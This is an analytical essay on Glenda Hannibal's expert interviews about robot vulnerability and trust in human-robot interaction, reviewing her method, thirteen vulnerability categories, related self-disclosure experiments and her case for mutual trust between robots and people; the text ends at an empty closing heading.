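# Glenda Hannibal's expert interviews on robot vulnerability and trust

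## The study and the research on trust it came from

Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) study how people and robots deal with each other. Much of their work concerns trust: when people trust a robot, when they should, and what designers can do about both. The philosopher Glenda Hannibal approached the subject by studying the robot's own vulnerability. She interviewed eight robotics experts about the ways a robot can be vulnerable and drew thirteen kinds of vulnerability from their answers, including worn parts, hacking and corridors too narrow for the robot. Much of the danger comes from people. Hannibal and Weiss (2022), in *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, report that people were the second most frequent theme in the interviews, coded 57 times, and that several experts described humans who kick, push and hit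 robots on purpose.

The study exists in three versions. Hannibal first published it alone as a late-breaking report, *Focusing on the Vulnerabilities of Robots through Expert Interviews* (pp. 288–293), in the companion proceedings of HRI 2021, the field's main yearly conference. The 2022 book chapter, which she wrote with her doctoral supervisor Astrid Weiss, reprints the account of the interviews within a longer philosophical argument. The third version is chapter 6 of her 2022 dissertation, *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation*, and follows two chapters on online studies of how vulnerable people feel with a robot that helps them shop for clothes. Vicky Charisi co-wrote the paper on the first of those online studies but not the interview study.

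Hannibal did this work in the Faculty of Informatics at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, where she was the first philosopher to join the human-computer interaction group. Her training shows in the order of her argument, since she first asks what sort of trust a person can have in a machine at all and then turns to what can go wrong with a robot.

### Reliance and interpersonal trust

Ordinary trust in things is reliance. People count on a thing to perform as expected, such as an alarm clock to ring or a chair to hold them. Hannibal and Weiss tie this kind of trust to plans, in which someone has a goal, picks a means to it, and depends on an object to do its part. In robotics, this trust becomes a prediction about a robot's performance, and its actual performance determines whether the prediction was justified. The designer's job is to bring trust to the right level, so that people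 don't neglect a working robot or rely on a faulty one.

Interpersonal trust, the kind people place in each other, also involves the trusted person's motives and goodwill. Hannibal borrows an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley to show the difference. If a friend promises to look after a glass vase and carelessly breaks it, the owner may feel betrayed and want an apology. If a shelf collapses under the same vase, the owner may well be upset, but feeling betrayed by the shelf would be out of place.

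By that test, a robot is in the same category as the shelf. HRI researchers still applied the idea of interpersonal trust to robots because designers had started to build social robots, which have faces and voices and give and respond to social cues. People tend to read intentions into such behaviour. They wonder whether the robot is considering their interests, and they blame it when things go badly. Hannibal calls this apparent agency. She takes no position on whether anyone really believes that the robot has a mind, since she only needs people to treat it as an agent while they deal with it. Her evidence includes a 2017 comparison by Kessler and colleagues of two trust questionnaires, one made for machine-like systems and one for human-like robots, which gave different results in a social scenario. This is a reason not to substitute one questionnaire for the other, but it doesn't show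 that people credit robots with goodwill.

One objection to the idea of trust in robots is that a robot has no motives that a person could trust. Hannibal and Weiss take this objection from a 2012 panel discussion by Atkinson and colleagues, who noted that some researchers reject the analogy with human trust because a robot cannot reciprocate. Hannibal grants that robots and people are different kinds of thing. In what she calls the event approach, she asks whether an interaction counts as trust instead of whether the robot has the properties of something that can be trusted.

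### Why trust needs vulnerability

Hannibal names three preconditions for trust to occur: risk, which is the possibility of harm; uncertainty, which is the likelihood of harm in the future; and vulnerability, which she and Weiss define almost circularly. The performance *Rest Energy* (1980) illustrates vulnerability. The artists Marina Abramović and Ulay held a drawn bow between them, with Ulay gripping the arrow and its point aimed at Abramović's heart. Small microphones under their shirts picked up their quickening heartbeats. For about four minutes, any slip or lapse of attention could have killed her. She later called the piece "the ultimate portrait of trust."

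Hannibal and Weiss draw on the sociologist Barbara Misztal, who wrote in 2011 that "in the absence of vulnerability trust is not required." A person whom nothing could harm, and who could meet every need alone, would have no use for trust. Abramović would likewise have nothing to trust Ulay with if there were no arrow on the string. Hannibal also cites a case by the philosophers Wanderer and Townsend, in which a parent watches the babysitter through a hidden camera. The parent gathers excellent evidence about the babysitter, but in doing so removes the vulnerability that trusting the babysitter would have involved.

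Engineers mostly see vulnerability as a fault to remove. Hannibal finds this attitude in HRI too, where researchers had put much work into reducing risk (through safer designs) and uncertainty (through robots that explain themselves or look familiar), but very little into vulnerability, the third precondition for trust. The field's most cited definition of trust, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. When Alan Wagner, one of the roboticists Hannibal interviewed, adapted that definition with colleagues in 2018, they replaced vulnerability with risk, because risk is easier to define precisely and to compute on a robot. The sociologist Sherry Turkle had also raised a moral worry, warning that companion robots exploit lonely people, who are vulnerable to the offer of company without the demands of friendship.

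Hannibal and Weiss argue that a field that tries to eliminate vulnerability will also eliminate the need for trust. The logic is sound, but it gives engineers no reason to leave a robot more dangerous than necessary. Engineers can remove most of the ways a robot might hurt someone and still leave that person vulnerable enough for trust to matter.

The argument still has a gap here, because Misztal's point concerns only whoever does the trusting. It shows that a person who trusts a robot must be open to harm, but it doesn't yet cover the robot's own weaknesses. The robot's weaknesses become a precondition of trust only if the robot also has to rely on people, a step Hannibal takes later. The experimenters who brought vulnerability into HRI had already made the robot the vulnerable one, almost entirely through what it said.

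### Robots that admit to weakness

Hannibal and Weiss discuss five such experiments, all of which rely on robot self-disclosure, meaning scripted statements by a robot about its mistakes, limits or feelings. The method is appealing because a sentence is easy to add, remove or reword, so an experimenter can compare a group that gets the vulnerable robot with a group that gets the neutral one.

The earliest of the five, *Colleague vs. Tool* (Siino, Chung and Hinds, 2008), is only indirectly about trust. In the study, people worked with a robot on a repair task. According to Hannibal and Weiss, people liked the robot more but felt less in control when it disclosed feelings.

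In *Effects of blame on trust in human robot interaction*, Kaniarasu and Steinfeld (2014) gave a robot three personalities, which blamed errors on the user, the robot itself, or the team of the two. They found that blame affects trust, but later researchers disagree about whether self-blame raises or lowers it. Hannibal and Weiss report that self-blame made the robot seem less trustworthy. Sebo, Traeger and colleagues (2018), in *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability*, report that it raised trust compared with blaming the person or the team. Both could be right if self-blame lowers trust, but blaming the person or the team lowers it more.

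An experiment from the same 2021 conference as Hannibal's report lends some support to the second reading. In *I think you are doing a bad job!*, van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021) had sixty people play an image-counting game with the humanoid robot Pepper and rigged the ranking so that every pair came sixth. Pepper then blamed either itself or its partner, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. People rated the robot more positively when it blamed itself than when it blamed them, and apparently most positively when it took blame it did not deserve. Pepper always blamed someone, so the experiment leaves open whether people would rate a robot more positively for accepting blame than for saying nothing.

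In *Tell Me More* (2016), Martelaro, Nneji and colleagues made the clearest claim that vulnerability builds trust. Sixty-one high-school students, aged 14 to 18, built a small electronic circuit under the guidance of a robot tutor. For about half of them, the robot made remarks such as "Sometimes I get lonely. I don't have many friends." The others heard neutral facts about its hardware. The researchers separately varied whether the robot moved its arms and changed its face and colour. Students felt more companionship with the vulnerable robot and trusted it more, giving it an average trust score of 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the neutral one. Expressive movement made no significant difference to trust.

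The trust result is weaker than it looks. The original questionnaire had ten items on the robot's ability, integrity and benevolence, and it showed no significant effect. The researchers then saw that scores on most of the items were so high in every group that those items could not show a difference. They kept the three items without that problem, one for each aspect of trust, and found the difference on those. Their reason for dropping the other items was sensible, but they did it after looking at the scores, and nobody had validated the shortened scale. They also did not ask the students whether the robot had seemed vulnerable.

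Sebo and colleagues studied teams rather than pairs. They analyzed 35 teams of three people and a small humanoid robot called Echo, who played thirty rounds of a tablet game about building railway routes. The researchers rigged the game so that every player, including Echo, caused two failures. In some teams, Echo ended each round with a neutral report on the score. In the others, it told jokes and personal stories, expressed self-doubt, and admitted its mistakes: "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round."

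The researchers watched what people did after a failure. With the vulnerable robot, players who had made a mistake explained it to the others in 71% of cases, against 51% with the neutral robot. They also consoled each other more (20% against 13%) and laughed together more (31% against 19%). People also looked at Echo and answered it more often. But the researchers found no difference in a survey of psychological safety, meaning how free people feel to take risks in front of their team. The three behaviours between teammates that differed were among sixteen the researchers report, and each difference only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance. With sixteen comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result.

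In 2020 largely the same researchers published a larger experiment, *Vulnerable Robots Positively Shape Human Conversational Dynamics in a Human-Robot Team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues). It compared 51 groups whose robot made vulnerable statements, neutral statements, or no statements at the end of each round. The blame experiment had no silent robot for comparison. People with the vulnerable robot talked substantially more with each other, shared the conversation somewhat more evenly, and thought better of their group. Sebo told Scientific American that the aim was to learn how robots might shape "the way that people react to each other," which is a different question from whether people trust the robot.

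The five experiments disagree about trust, partly because they measured different things. Only two included direct questions about trust in the robot. In one, the direction of the effect is disputed, and the other relies on three questionnaire items.

Hannibal has two objections to the idea of vulnerability behind all five. One is that self-disclosure imitates human vulnerability. Robots fail in their own ways, as research on robot faults and hacking had already shown, and these overlap only partly with the ways people come to harm. The tutor's script supports her point. Martelaro and colleagues gave the line "My memory module is 2 kilobytes", which states a hardware limit, to the *low*-vulnerability robot. The vulnerable one said it sometimes worried about running out of memory. Both robots had the same hardware, and the experiment varied their talk of feelings.

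The other complaint is that a script leaves out the situation. For Hannibal and Weiss, vulnerability arises between particular parties at a particular moment and changes as they interact, so an experimenter can't create it by giving a robot lines to say. Martelaro and colleagues had partly recognized this. They suggested that a future study might put the robot in a position where it needed help, and they noticed that their students had been wiring circuits directly onto the robot's body, which may have made it seem vulnerable regardless of what it said.

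In the dissertation, Hannibal goes further, claiming that none of the studies defines vulnerability and that they equate it with a robot's errors. This is unfair to Sebo and colleagues, who define an expression of vulnerability as a message about oneself that puts the speaker at interpersonal risk. Yet their definition supports her first complaint, because a person who admits to a mistake risks the team's contempt, while it is hard to say what Echo risked.

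The scripts could not help identify a robot's weaknesses, which may differ from a person's. So Hannibal asked people who build and study robots in which way robots could be considered vulnerable.

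## How the interviews were done and whether "vulnerable" fits a robot

Hannibal studied robot vulnerability indirectly, by interviewing experts, because she saw no direct way to do it. In her online studies she could ask people whether a robot had made them uncomfortable, but a robot has no inner life to report, so somebody else has to describe its weaknesses. She writes that robots cannot "speak for themselves," adapting a remark by the sociologist Bruno Latour about scientific facts.

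Hannibal interviewed roboticists because people who have hardly met a robot tend to describe what they imagine one to be. Experts know what robots can do and can say which weaknesses appear across many uses. The method comes from sociology, where researchers call it the systematic expert interview. The interviewer treats the expert as an informant about a field and takes little interest in the expert as a person. This works well for questions about hardware and software but less well for questions about how people treat robots, since a nurse or cleaner who shares a corridor with a robot every day may have seen as much of that as the engineer who built it.

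### Eight experts and five questions

Hannibal looked for people with a background in robotics, work experience in HRI or social robotics, or a research interest in trust. Ideally an expert would meet all three criteria, but one was enough. She also asked the experts to recommend colleagues. Eight people took part, one of them anonymously.

| Expert | Affiliation at the time | Fields |
|---|---|---|
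| Justus Piater | University of Innsbruck | computer vision, machine learning, robotics |
| Alan Wagner | Penn State University | AI, robotics, HRI, robot ethics, trust |
| Marc Hanheide | University of Lincoln | AI, robotics, HRI, social robotics |
| Birgit Graf | Fraunhofer IPA, a German engineering institute | HRI, service robotics, applications |
| Kristin Schaefer-Lay | U.S. Army Research Laboratory | robotics, HRI, teams, trust |
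| Michael Zillich | Blue Danube Robotics, an Austrian company | computer vision, robotics, HRI |
| Paul Robinette | University of Massachusetts Lowell | robotics, HRI, trust |
| Anonymous | – | social robotics, HRI, AI, trust |

Only four of the eight experts have trust among their fields. That matters little for listing technical weaknesses, but the other four may never have considered how those weaknesses relate to trust.

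The interviews ran from December 2019 to June 2020. Hannibal calls this nine months, although the dates span seven at most. She held the first interview in person and the rest over Skype because of the pandemic. TU Wien had no ethics board to approve the study at the time, so the head of the university's service for responsible research advised her on her project description and consent form. The form allowed her to quote the experts by name.

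Each interview took 30 to 40 minutes, in English. After inviting the experts to talk about their own work, Hannibal put five questions to them:

1. What future uses do they see for "agent-like robotic systems"?
2. How and when can one call such a system vulnerable?
3. How would they rank these vulnerabilities by importance?
4. Who would be worse off if nobody addressed them?
5. What would it take to make such systems less vulnerable?

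Hannibal deliberately did not define "vulnerable", because she wanted to find out whether roboticists could make sense of the word when applied to a robot. Some asked her what she meant. This was a good test, though the wording of the questions weakened it a little. The second question is only about how and when a robot can be vulnerable, which presupposes that it can be. The third originally included the phrase "system-centered vulnerabilities", which directs the expert's attention to the machine rather than its surroundings. The fifth presupposes that less vulnerability is better, which is the engineering attitude Hannibal set out to challenge.

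A larger problem is that neither Hannibal and Weiss nor the dissertation reports separate results for the last three questions, so readers do not learn how the experts ranked the vulnerabilities, whom they expected to suffer from them, or what remedies they proposed. The closest thing to a ranking is that the theme of people had the second most mentions, but frequency is a poor guide to importance. An expert may mention a broken robot several times without thinking it the most serious problem. Hannibal proposes a later online survey in which lay people would rank the vulnerabilities, so that researchers could compare their views with the experts' views, but that comparison would need the experts' own ranking.

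### From recordings to categories

Hannibal worked from verbatim transcripts and analyzed only the words, not tone or pauses. She used in vivo coding, which means labeling each passage with the speaker's own words instead of a term from theory. Over several rounds, she merged codes with similar content into thirteen categories and sorted those into four themes: the robot's body, its processing of information, the people around it and its setting.

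Hannibal took the names of her categories partly from earlier classifications of robot failures and of security holes in robots, although in vivo coding is meant to keep the analysis close to what the experts said. She later defends the categories on the grounds that they align well with this earlier work, but some of that agreement comes from her choice of labels. The agreement would be stronger evidence if someone who had never seen the earlier classifications had sorted the same transcripts into similar groups.

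Hannibal coded the expert interviews alone. In her second online study, two researchers independently analysed eleven interviews and then compared their codes to guard against one person's bias. The published versions of the expert study contain small discrepancies of the kind a second reader tends to catch. The count for the theme of people is 57 in the book chapter and 59 in the dissertation. Both versions quote an expert's warning that abuse "will become an issue for their operation", but the chapter credits it to Schaefer-Lay and the dissertation to Hanheide. These discrepancies don't change any of the categories, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact count.

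Given more time and better access, Hannibal would have liked to do another five to ten interviews to be more confident in her categories. She nevertheless states that she reached saturation, the point at which further material yields no new categories, which is hard to square with wanting more interviews. The claim would be convincing if the last few interviews had added nothing new, but she does not say in which interview each category first appeared. She considers the sample rich enough for a first exploration. Eight long conversations with experienced people are useful for that purpose because they can show that a kind of vulnerability exists, although they can't show that the list is complete.

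All eight experts came from or worked in Europe or North America. Hannibal cites research suggesting that cultural background shapes what people expect of robots, and she sees no reason to think experts are exempt. This probably matters little when experts discuss a worn tyre or a flat battery, but it could matter more when they judge which human behaviour towards a robot counts as abuse.

### What the experts made of the word

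Wagner objected most directly. "Vulnerability is just not a topic that's really very well suited for robots," he told Hannibal. He thought the word suggests that a robot has volition or intentions. For the same reason, he had hesitated over the usual definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable and turned to one based on risk. This conceptual reason adds to the practical one that he and his colleagues gave in 2018.

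Wagner's objection is stronger against that definition than against the word "vulnerable". A willingness to be vulnerable requires something like a will, but computer scientists have long applied the word to things without one. Hannibal's own survey of the literature includes a Robot Vulnerability Scoring System, which Vilches and colleagues built in 2018 to rate security flaws in robots, and using it doesn't imply that robots have intentions. The word therefore has at least two senses that matter here: being open to damage or failure, and knowing about that exposure and accepting it. A robot can easily be vulnerable in the first sense, and Wagner's doubt is about acceptance.

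Graf similarly found it hard to think of a robot as vulnerable because "for me it's an attribute that's so human", and she suggested talking about "situations where the robot could run into problems" instead. Hannibal presents this as a conceptual tension, but Graf's paraphrase is very close to Hannibal's own conclusion, which ties a robot's vulnerability to the many ways it can fail to carry out its task. They seem to disagree mainly about the word "vulnerable".

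Robinette was comfortable calling robots vulnerable. He thought they were "already pretty vulnerable" compared with what the public expects, since robots in films are super strong and super fast, while real ones "cannot get over a single step" or mistake a bush for an obstacle. HRI researchers call this mismatch the expectation gap, and Hannibal connects it to trust because disappointed expectations can turn into fear.

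Schaefer-Lay suggested that people in different settings should ask themselves "how vulnerable does the system need to be to me?" In the military the answer is almost always not at all, but in healthcare some vulnerability in the robot might help to build trust. She suggested this even though the questions she was answering treated vulnerability as something to reduce. But it is one expert's suggestion, and the self-disclosure experiments that might support it measured the effects of what a robot said, which may have little to do with how easily it breaks.

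The experts could use the word "vulnerable" for robots, though some wanted a different one. It is harder to tell whether the word adds anything to "failure" or "fault". Hannibal chose it to stay open to problems that existing lists of faults might miss, especially those that appear only when people and robots meet. A corridor too narrow for a robot is a fair example, since nothing in the robot has failed. She leaves it to later research whether people would regard a robot's shortcomings as vulnerabilities.

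### The property argument and the event approach

Behind Wagner's and Graf's unease lies an older philosophical objection, that a robot is the wrong kind of thing to trust in the way one trusts a person. Hannibal and Weiss set it out as an argument about properties:

1. A thing belongs to a certain category if and only if it has a certain property.
2. Everything in that category is a fitting target of interpersonal trust.
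3. No inanimate object has the property.
4. A robot is an inanimate object.

It follows that a robot does not belong to the category. Strictly, the premises do not yet show that a robot is an unfitting target of trust, because the second premise allows for fitting targets outside the category. A defender would add that there are none, which is plainly how the argument is meant to be read.

In the dissertation, Hannibal considers two candidates for the missing property. One is a mind with beliefs, intentions, desires and emotions, which robots can at best simulate. The other is the capacity for moral reasoning. She illustrates the moral requirement with a woman who hires a hitman to kill her boss. The woman may well trust him to do the job, since that takes only reliability, but she would be foolish to trust him with her own life, because that takes some concern for other people and a commitment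 not to harm them. Engineers can program a robot to follow ethical rules, but in Hannibal's view this doesn't make it care about anyone.

She does not dispute any of the premises but responds with the event approach, which starts from the interaction. The properties of the person and the robot are still part of the event, but they no longer determine in advance whether researchers may speak of trust. Instead, an observer would look at the circumstances, including whether the three preconditions of risk, uncertainty and vulnerability are present.

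This move has the advantage of fitting what people do. Hannibal quotes the philosopher Jonathan Tallant, who accepts that it would be inappropriate to feel betrayed by a shelf but thinks he could feel that way anyway: "I am capable of doing the inappropriate." If people treat robots as agents they can trust or blame, researchers need some way to study that, whatever philosophers conclude about robots' minds.

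The event approach is still an unfinished reply to the property argument, though, as Hannibal acknowledges in her conclusion. She hopes to develop it using process philosophy, which takes change to be more basic than things. Her approach relies on events having a criterion of identity, a principle for deciding when two descriptions refer to the same event. Philosophers do not agree on what that principle is. Even if they did, it would not establish whether an event is an instance of trust, which is what HRI researchers need to know.

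The preconditions alone cannot settle that. Someone who puts a precious vase on a shelf also faces risk and uncertainty and is vulnerable to loss, yet this is the standard example of mere reliance. In Hannibal's account, the robot differs from the shelf because it appears to have agency. She calls apparent agency a sufficient criterion of interpersonal trust and the preconditions necessary ones. Taken literally, the two claims can't both be true, because a person with nothing to lose could deal with a very lifelike robot and meet the sufficient criterion without the necessary ones. She presumably means that apparent agency is enough on the robot's side and that the robot doesn't need a real mind. But then whether an event counts as trust again depends on a property of the robot, or at least on how it appears to people.

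The approach therefore works better as a research policy than as a rebuttal. It lets researchers describe trust in robots without first settling whether that trust is warranted, but someone still has to ask whether it is, because an interaction can be an event of trust and also a mistake. Hannibal quotes Atkinson and Clark's 2013 warning that the mental shortcuts people use to judge each other are likely to mislead them about machines, with "inappropriate reliance" as one result.

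### Whose vulnerability trust requires

Hannibal and Weiss connect the event approach with vulnerability through the work of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. In a 2013 book, he argues that vulnerability arises in the relation between person and world, as people expose themselves to the world by eating, travelling, working or falling in love. He rejects the familiar views that it is an objective feature of a person, which an outsider can measure, or a feeling that only the person concerned can know. Hannibal and Weiss apply this to robots, arguing that a robot's vulnerability comes about when a person and a robot meet, and is neither a property of the machine nor just a person's perception.

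This is partly right, since a robot's width can be a weakness in one building and harmless in another. But in the passage they quote, Coeckelbergh also writes, "We are not vulnerable in the way a building or a bridge is vulnerable." He is distinguishing people, who put themselves at risk by what they do, from objects, to which damage simply happens. A robot seems to belong with the objects. Elsewhere in the book he allows that robots have their own kind of vulnerability, different from that of living bodies, but his view doesn't support the idea that they take part in vulnerability as people do.

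The interviews also don't fit the relational view well. Hannibal faults earlier experimenters for treating vulnerability as a property of the robot, detached from any situation. But she asked experts about robotic systems in general and sorted their answers into a list, much of which concerns the robot's hardware and software. She calls this an "analytical" exercise to explore what the concept covers. That is reasonable, but a study of relational vulnerability would have to observe particular people with particular robots.

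A more basic question is why a robot's vulnerability should matter to trust, since Hannibal's working definition in the dissertation mentions only the vulnerability of the one who trusts. The definition covers situations in which A might come to harm if B does not do something, and it is uncertain whether B can and will do it. In such a situation, A trusts B to do it if and only if A voluntarily accepts being vulnerable. This is also the usual assumption in the field. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues note in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that HRI studies often define trust as a process in which the truster becomes vulnerable to the trusted party. By this standard, a person with something to lose could trust a robot that nothing could damage or confuse.

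Hannibal also quotes the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who in 2021 left open "whether human-robot trust necessarily comes with a feeling of vulnerability". She raises this alongside the experts' doubts about the word "vulnerable", but it is a separate issue because it concerns what people feel, not what a robot is. A person can be vulnerable without feeling it, as when a passenger dozes in a self-driving car. In Hannibal's second online study, participants who said they had felt vulnerable with the shopping robot gave it lower trust ratings than those who had not. Her explanation is that vulnerability makes trust relevant but doesn't make people choose to trust.

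A robot's weaknesses can still affect a person's trust in less direct ways. They are one source of risk to the person. For example, a patient who depends on a robot to bring medicine is worse off if its battery dies. They may also affect how people feel about the robot. Coeckelbergh suggested in 2010 that people feel empathy for each other partly because each recognises the other as vulnerable, and that robots might one day become "vulnerability mirrors" of this kind. Hannibal adopts this idea but adds that robots need not copy human weaknesses to have this role. In both cases, however, the robot's vulnerability only raises or lowers trust.

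A robot's vulnerability can be a precondition for trust only if the robot is the one trusting. Hannibal's definition allows this, since the truster can be any autonomous agent that is able to trust. But the truster must accept vulnerability voluntarily, and Hannibal writes that robots have no choice about whether to engage with people. Either the definition needs a weaker condition for robots, or a robot that depends on people does not trust them in her sense. Wagner's version, which requires only that a robot estimate a risk and act on it, would supply such a condition, but it drops the word "vulnerability", which Hannibal wanted to keep.

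## The thirteen kinds of robot vulnerability and the case for mutual trust

Hannibal sorted the weaknesses that the experts described into thirteen categories under four themes:

| Theme | Where the weakness lies | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | the robot's physical parts | mechanical, sensory, functional, security |
| Processing | how it handles information | understanding, learning, decision-making |
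| People | those who meet or work with it | obstacle, perspective-taking, malicious |
| Setting | the circumstances of its use | infrastructure, environment, time |

Seven of the thirteen kinds of vulnerability concern the robot itself, and six concern its surroundings. The experts were describing the robots of 2019 and 2020, so their remarks about software may be out of date, though those about worn tyres and narrow corridors probably still apply.

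### Weaknesses in the machine

The mechanical vulnerabilities are the most obvious. Justus Piater found sensors and actuators (the parts that move a robot) "surprisingly fragile", and mentioned loose cables hanging off the machines. Birgit Graf mentioned tyres that wear down, and Kristin Schaefer-Lay mentioned batteries that hold less charge than when new. Schaefer-Lay said that anyone who puts a robot to real work has to know the life cycle of its parts.

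Functional vulnerabilities are breakdowns that interrupt a task. Michael Zillich's example was a malfunctioning cable, which could just as well count as a mechanical vulnerability. The two categories are hard to separate because a broken part usually interrupts the task too.

Zillich also described a deliberate vulnerability. He and his colleagues had developed a soft skin for robots, and if it is punctured, the robot can no longer move. This makes the robot easier to disable but also safer, and Zillich added that it protects the expensive equipment mounted on the robot. Muravyov and Cila's *Designing with Fallibility* describes a line of research that treats robot failures as design opportunities and not only as problems to eliminate. The skin fits that description only loosely, since it works more like a fuse: the engineers decided in advance what would happen when it gave way. It is still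 a better example of a useful weakness than a robot that talks about being lonely, but Zillich described a gain in safety, which is not in itself a gain in trust.

Piater thought robots were far behind people in sensing, and Graf pointed out that a robot has to keep monitoring its surroundings because they keep changing. Marc Hanheide recalled a robot in a home for older people that broke when it fell down a flight of stairs it had not detected in time.

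Several of the experts worried about security. Zillich imagined a hacked robot arm going berserk, while Schaefer-Lay worried about how reliable the information passing through a robot is. Paul Robinette expected the problem to grow as robots joined the "internet of things", everyday devices with network connections, many of them poorly secured. Hacking is grouped under the robot's body, which fits a 2019 observation by Kirschgens and colleagues that Hannibal quotes elsewhere. They noted that a hacked robot can injure someone, whereas the damage from a hacked computer mostly stays virtual.

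The first vulnerability under the theme of processing concerns understanding. Piater complained that robots have no conceptual framework for what is going on around them, so things go wrong as soon as something unexpected happens. An attacker can exploit this with adversarial input, which is data designed to cause errors in the software. Of all the experts' judgements, Piater's view of robots' understanding needs the most care when applied to later robots.

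Learning also makes robots vulnerable. Hanheide said that robots learn fast from the data people give them but cannot judge what is worth learning. The anonymous expert feared that robots would pick up bad behaviour from their developers, since they lack "a moral clause" that would let them tell right from wrong.

The same expert described robots that make decisions with incomplete information and so make more mistakes in new situations. Schaefer-Lay raised the harder case of a robot that defers too readily to its human teammate. If the two disagree and the robot automatically overrides its own reasoning in favour of the human's, serious damage could result when the human is wrong.

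### People and places

People mostly become obstacles to robots by accident. Graf's example was a home where the residents move the chairs around, so the robot cannot reach its target. Robinette had seen people do it deliberately, in a study where teams of humans and robots played Capture the Flag on open water. Each team tried to bring the other's flag back to its own camp without getting tagged. Human players forced robots off course by moving into slightly unsafe positions, knowing the robots would swerve to avoid them. Engineers can't simply remove this weakness, because a robot that didn't give way to people would be worse.

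Hannibal's perspective-taking category covers cases in which people endanger a robot because they don't know how it perceives the world. Hanheide's team had tried to teach people this with virtual-reality glasses that showed a scene from the robot's perspective. Graf, who had watched care-home staff and residents use robots wrongly, thought designers were responsible for addressing the problem and wanted robots that explain themselves.

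The malicious category includes sabotage and provocation as well as kicks and blows. Hanheide had observed workers who sabotaged robots to keep the machines from outperforming them. He also worried about people who provoke a learning robot until it picks up something inappropriate, which matters more for a robot than for a chatbot because a robot can do physical harm. However, "malicious" is a poor label for workers who fear losing their jobs to machines. They have a grievance, which an employer could do more to address than a robot designer could.

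The theme of setting covers what people tend to overlook when a robot works well in the laboratory. Infrastructure is the support behind the machine. Graf said that a robot at an early stage of real-world testing often needs "ten engineers standing around", and Zillich remembered safety certification as a big procedure. Problems in the environment include corridors too narrow to pass and the open water that could wreck Robinette's robots. People can also adapt the environment to the robot, as a friend of Hanheide's did when she more or less unconsciously rearranged her home after discovering where her robot got trapped.

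Unlike the other twelve categories, time mainly makes other weaknesses better or worse. Hanheide thought people pick on a robot most when it is new, to amuse themselves and to find its limits. Schaefer-Lay expected soldiers with more experience of a robot to stop overestimating it and sending it into dangers it was not built for. But she also distinguished problems that appear right away from those that appear only in the long run, and her example of the ageing battery is of the second kind.

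### One accident, three categories

Hanheide describes how a robot that his team was testing in a museum drove into a hole that construction workers had opened in the floor to reach some wiring. Hannibal first uses the accident to illustrate poor sensing, since the robot did not detect the hole. She returns to it when discussing understanding, because the robot could not interpret the signs that people put up to protect each other. The accident seems to come up a third time under perspective-taking, where Hanheide remarks that striped bands around construction work are a risk assessment made only for humans.

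Each account suggests a different fix. The engineers could add a downward-facing sensor or write software that detects warning tape. The workers could put up a solid barrier. Any of these might have saved the robot, so there is little point in arguing over which category the accident belongs to. The thirteen categories are more useful as a checklist for working out what went wrong than as a way to sort accidents into separate kinds.

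The overlap also affects the coding counts, since a single story like this one can add to the totals for embodiment, processing and people. Hannibal and Weiss rank the people theme second, with just under 60 coded passages, as does the dissertation. Neither source names the top theme or gives its total, so people may have been a close or distant second. The count also includes passages about misplaced chairs and misunderstood sensors, and Hannibal doesn't report how many concerned deliberate abuse.

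*Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020), which Hanheide and Weiss co-wrote, gives a rough indication of how common abuse is in practice. It analyses the logs of a mobile robot that worked in a care home for a total of just over a year, with no technician on site. The robot gave out information and took part in therapy sessions, and people interacted with it about 3.5 times per hour of operation. Someone pushed it forcefully or tampered with it on purpose in about one interaction in 200, or once every 57 hours of operation. The robot met a navigation problem that it could not solve alone about once every two hours, nearly thirty times as often.

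Tolmeijer and colleagues then scored each type of failure by multiplying its probability by its impact. Deliberate misuse had the lowest score, at 2, against 9 for software failures. They call their calculations back-of-the-envelope, and impact here means the effect on people's trust in the robot, so the score leaves out any damage a hard push does to the robot. People are also probably gentler with robots in a care home than in a shopping mall. Still, in the one deployment with figures, malice rarely caused problems, but getting stuck was routine. The experts may have talked about abuse so much because it is memorable, or because it surprised them, as it did Hannibal, who had not expected people's intentions to be among the main weaknesses of robots.

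### From abuse to mutual trust

She builds the rest of her argument on that surprise. People kick, block and sabotage robots, and she expects them to do so more often as robots move into public places. Tasks that people and robots share depend on some trust in both directions. Researchers who study whether people can trust robots should therefore also study whether robots can trust people.

The care-home robot is good evidence for the middle step, at least if trust means only dependence. Its logs contain 1,605 occasions when it had to ask for help with navigation. A robot like that can do its work only if the people nearby are willing to help.

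Abuse is a less obvious starting point for the argument. A passer-by who kicks a delivery robot is not sharing a task with it, so the kick is not a failure of mutual trust. The workers who sabotaged their robots fit the argument better, and so does Schaefer-Lay's example of a robot that gives way to a mistaken teammate, in which nobody means any harm. Her example bears directly on when a robot should go along with a person's judgement, and Hannibal could have used it here.

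Abuse does add a reason to think about motives. If people failed robots only through clumsiness, a robot would need to judge only their competence. When some people want it to fail, their intentions matter too, and a concern with intentions is what separates interpersonal trust from reliance. The old objection that a robot is the wrong kind of thing to trust no longer applies, because the one being trusted is now a human, who can have goodwill or lack it, but there is still doubt about whether a robot can trust at all.

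Hannibal also sees an ethical difficulty, drawn from the philosopher Annette Baier. In a 1986 article, Baier criticised philosophers in the liberal tradition for modelling trust on a contract between two parties with equal power and capabilities. Many of the relationships in which people most need care and cooperation are unequal, and some are involuntary. Baier proposed to understand trust as reliance on another's goodwill. An account of mutual trust that presupposes equals will not fit robots and people, who are plainly unequal. A robot has no choice about whether to deal with people, and in Hannibal's view it can at most be a "moral patient", something that people may have duties towards but that has no duties of its own.

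This is a problem for the contract model, but less clearly one for mutual trust. Baier argued that trust exists, and matters a great deal, between unequal parties who did not choose each other. On her account, the robot's weak position would not prevent it from trusting someone, but it would need to be able to rely on a person's goodwill *as* goodwill. Nothing in the interviews suggests that the robots of 2020 could do that. Hannibal's definition, which includes voluntary acceptance of vulnerability, is harder for a robot to meet than Baier's.

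### Repairing trust and granting rights

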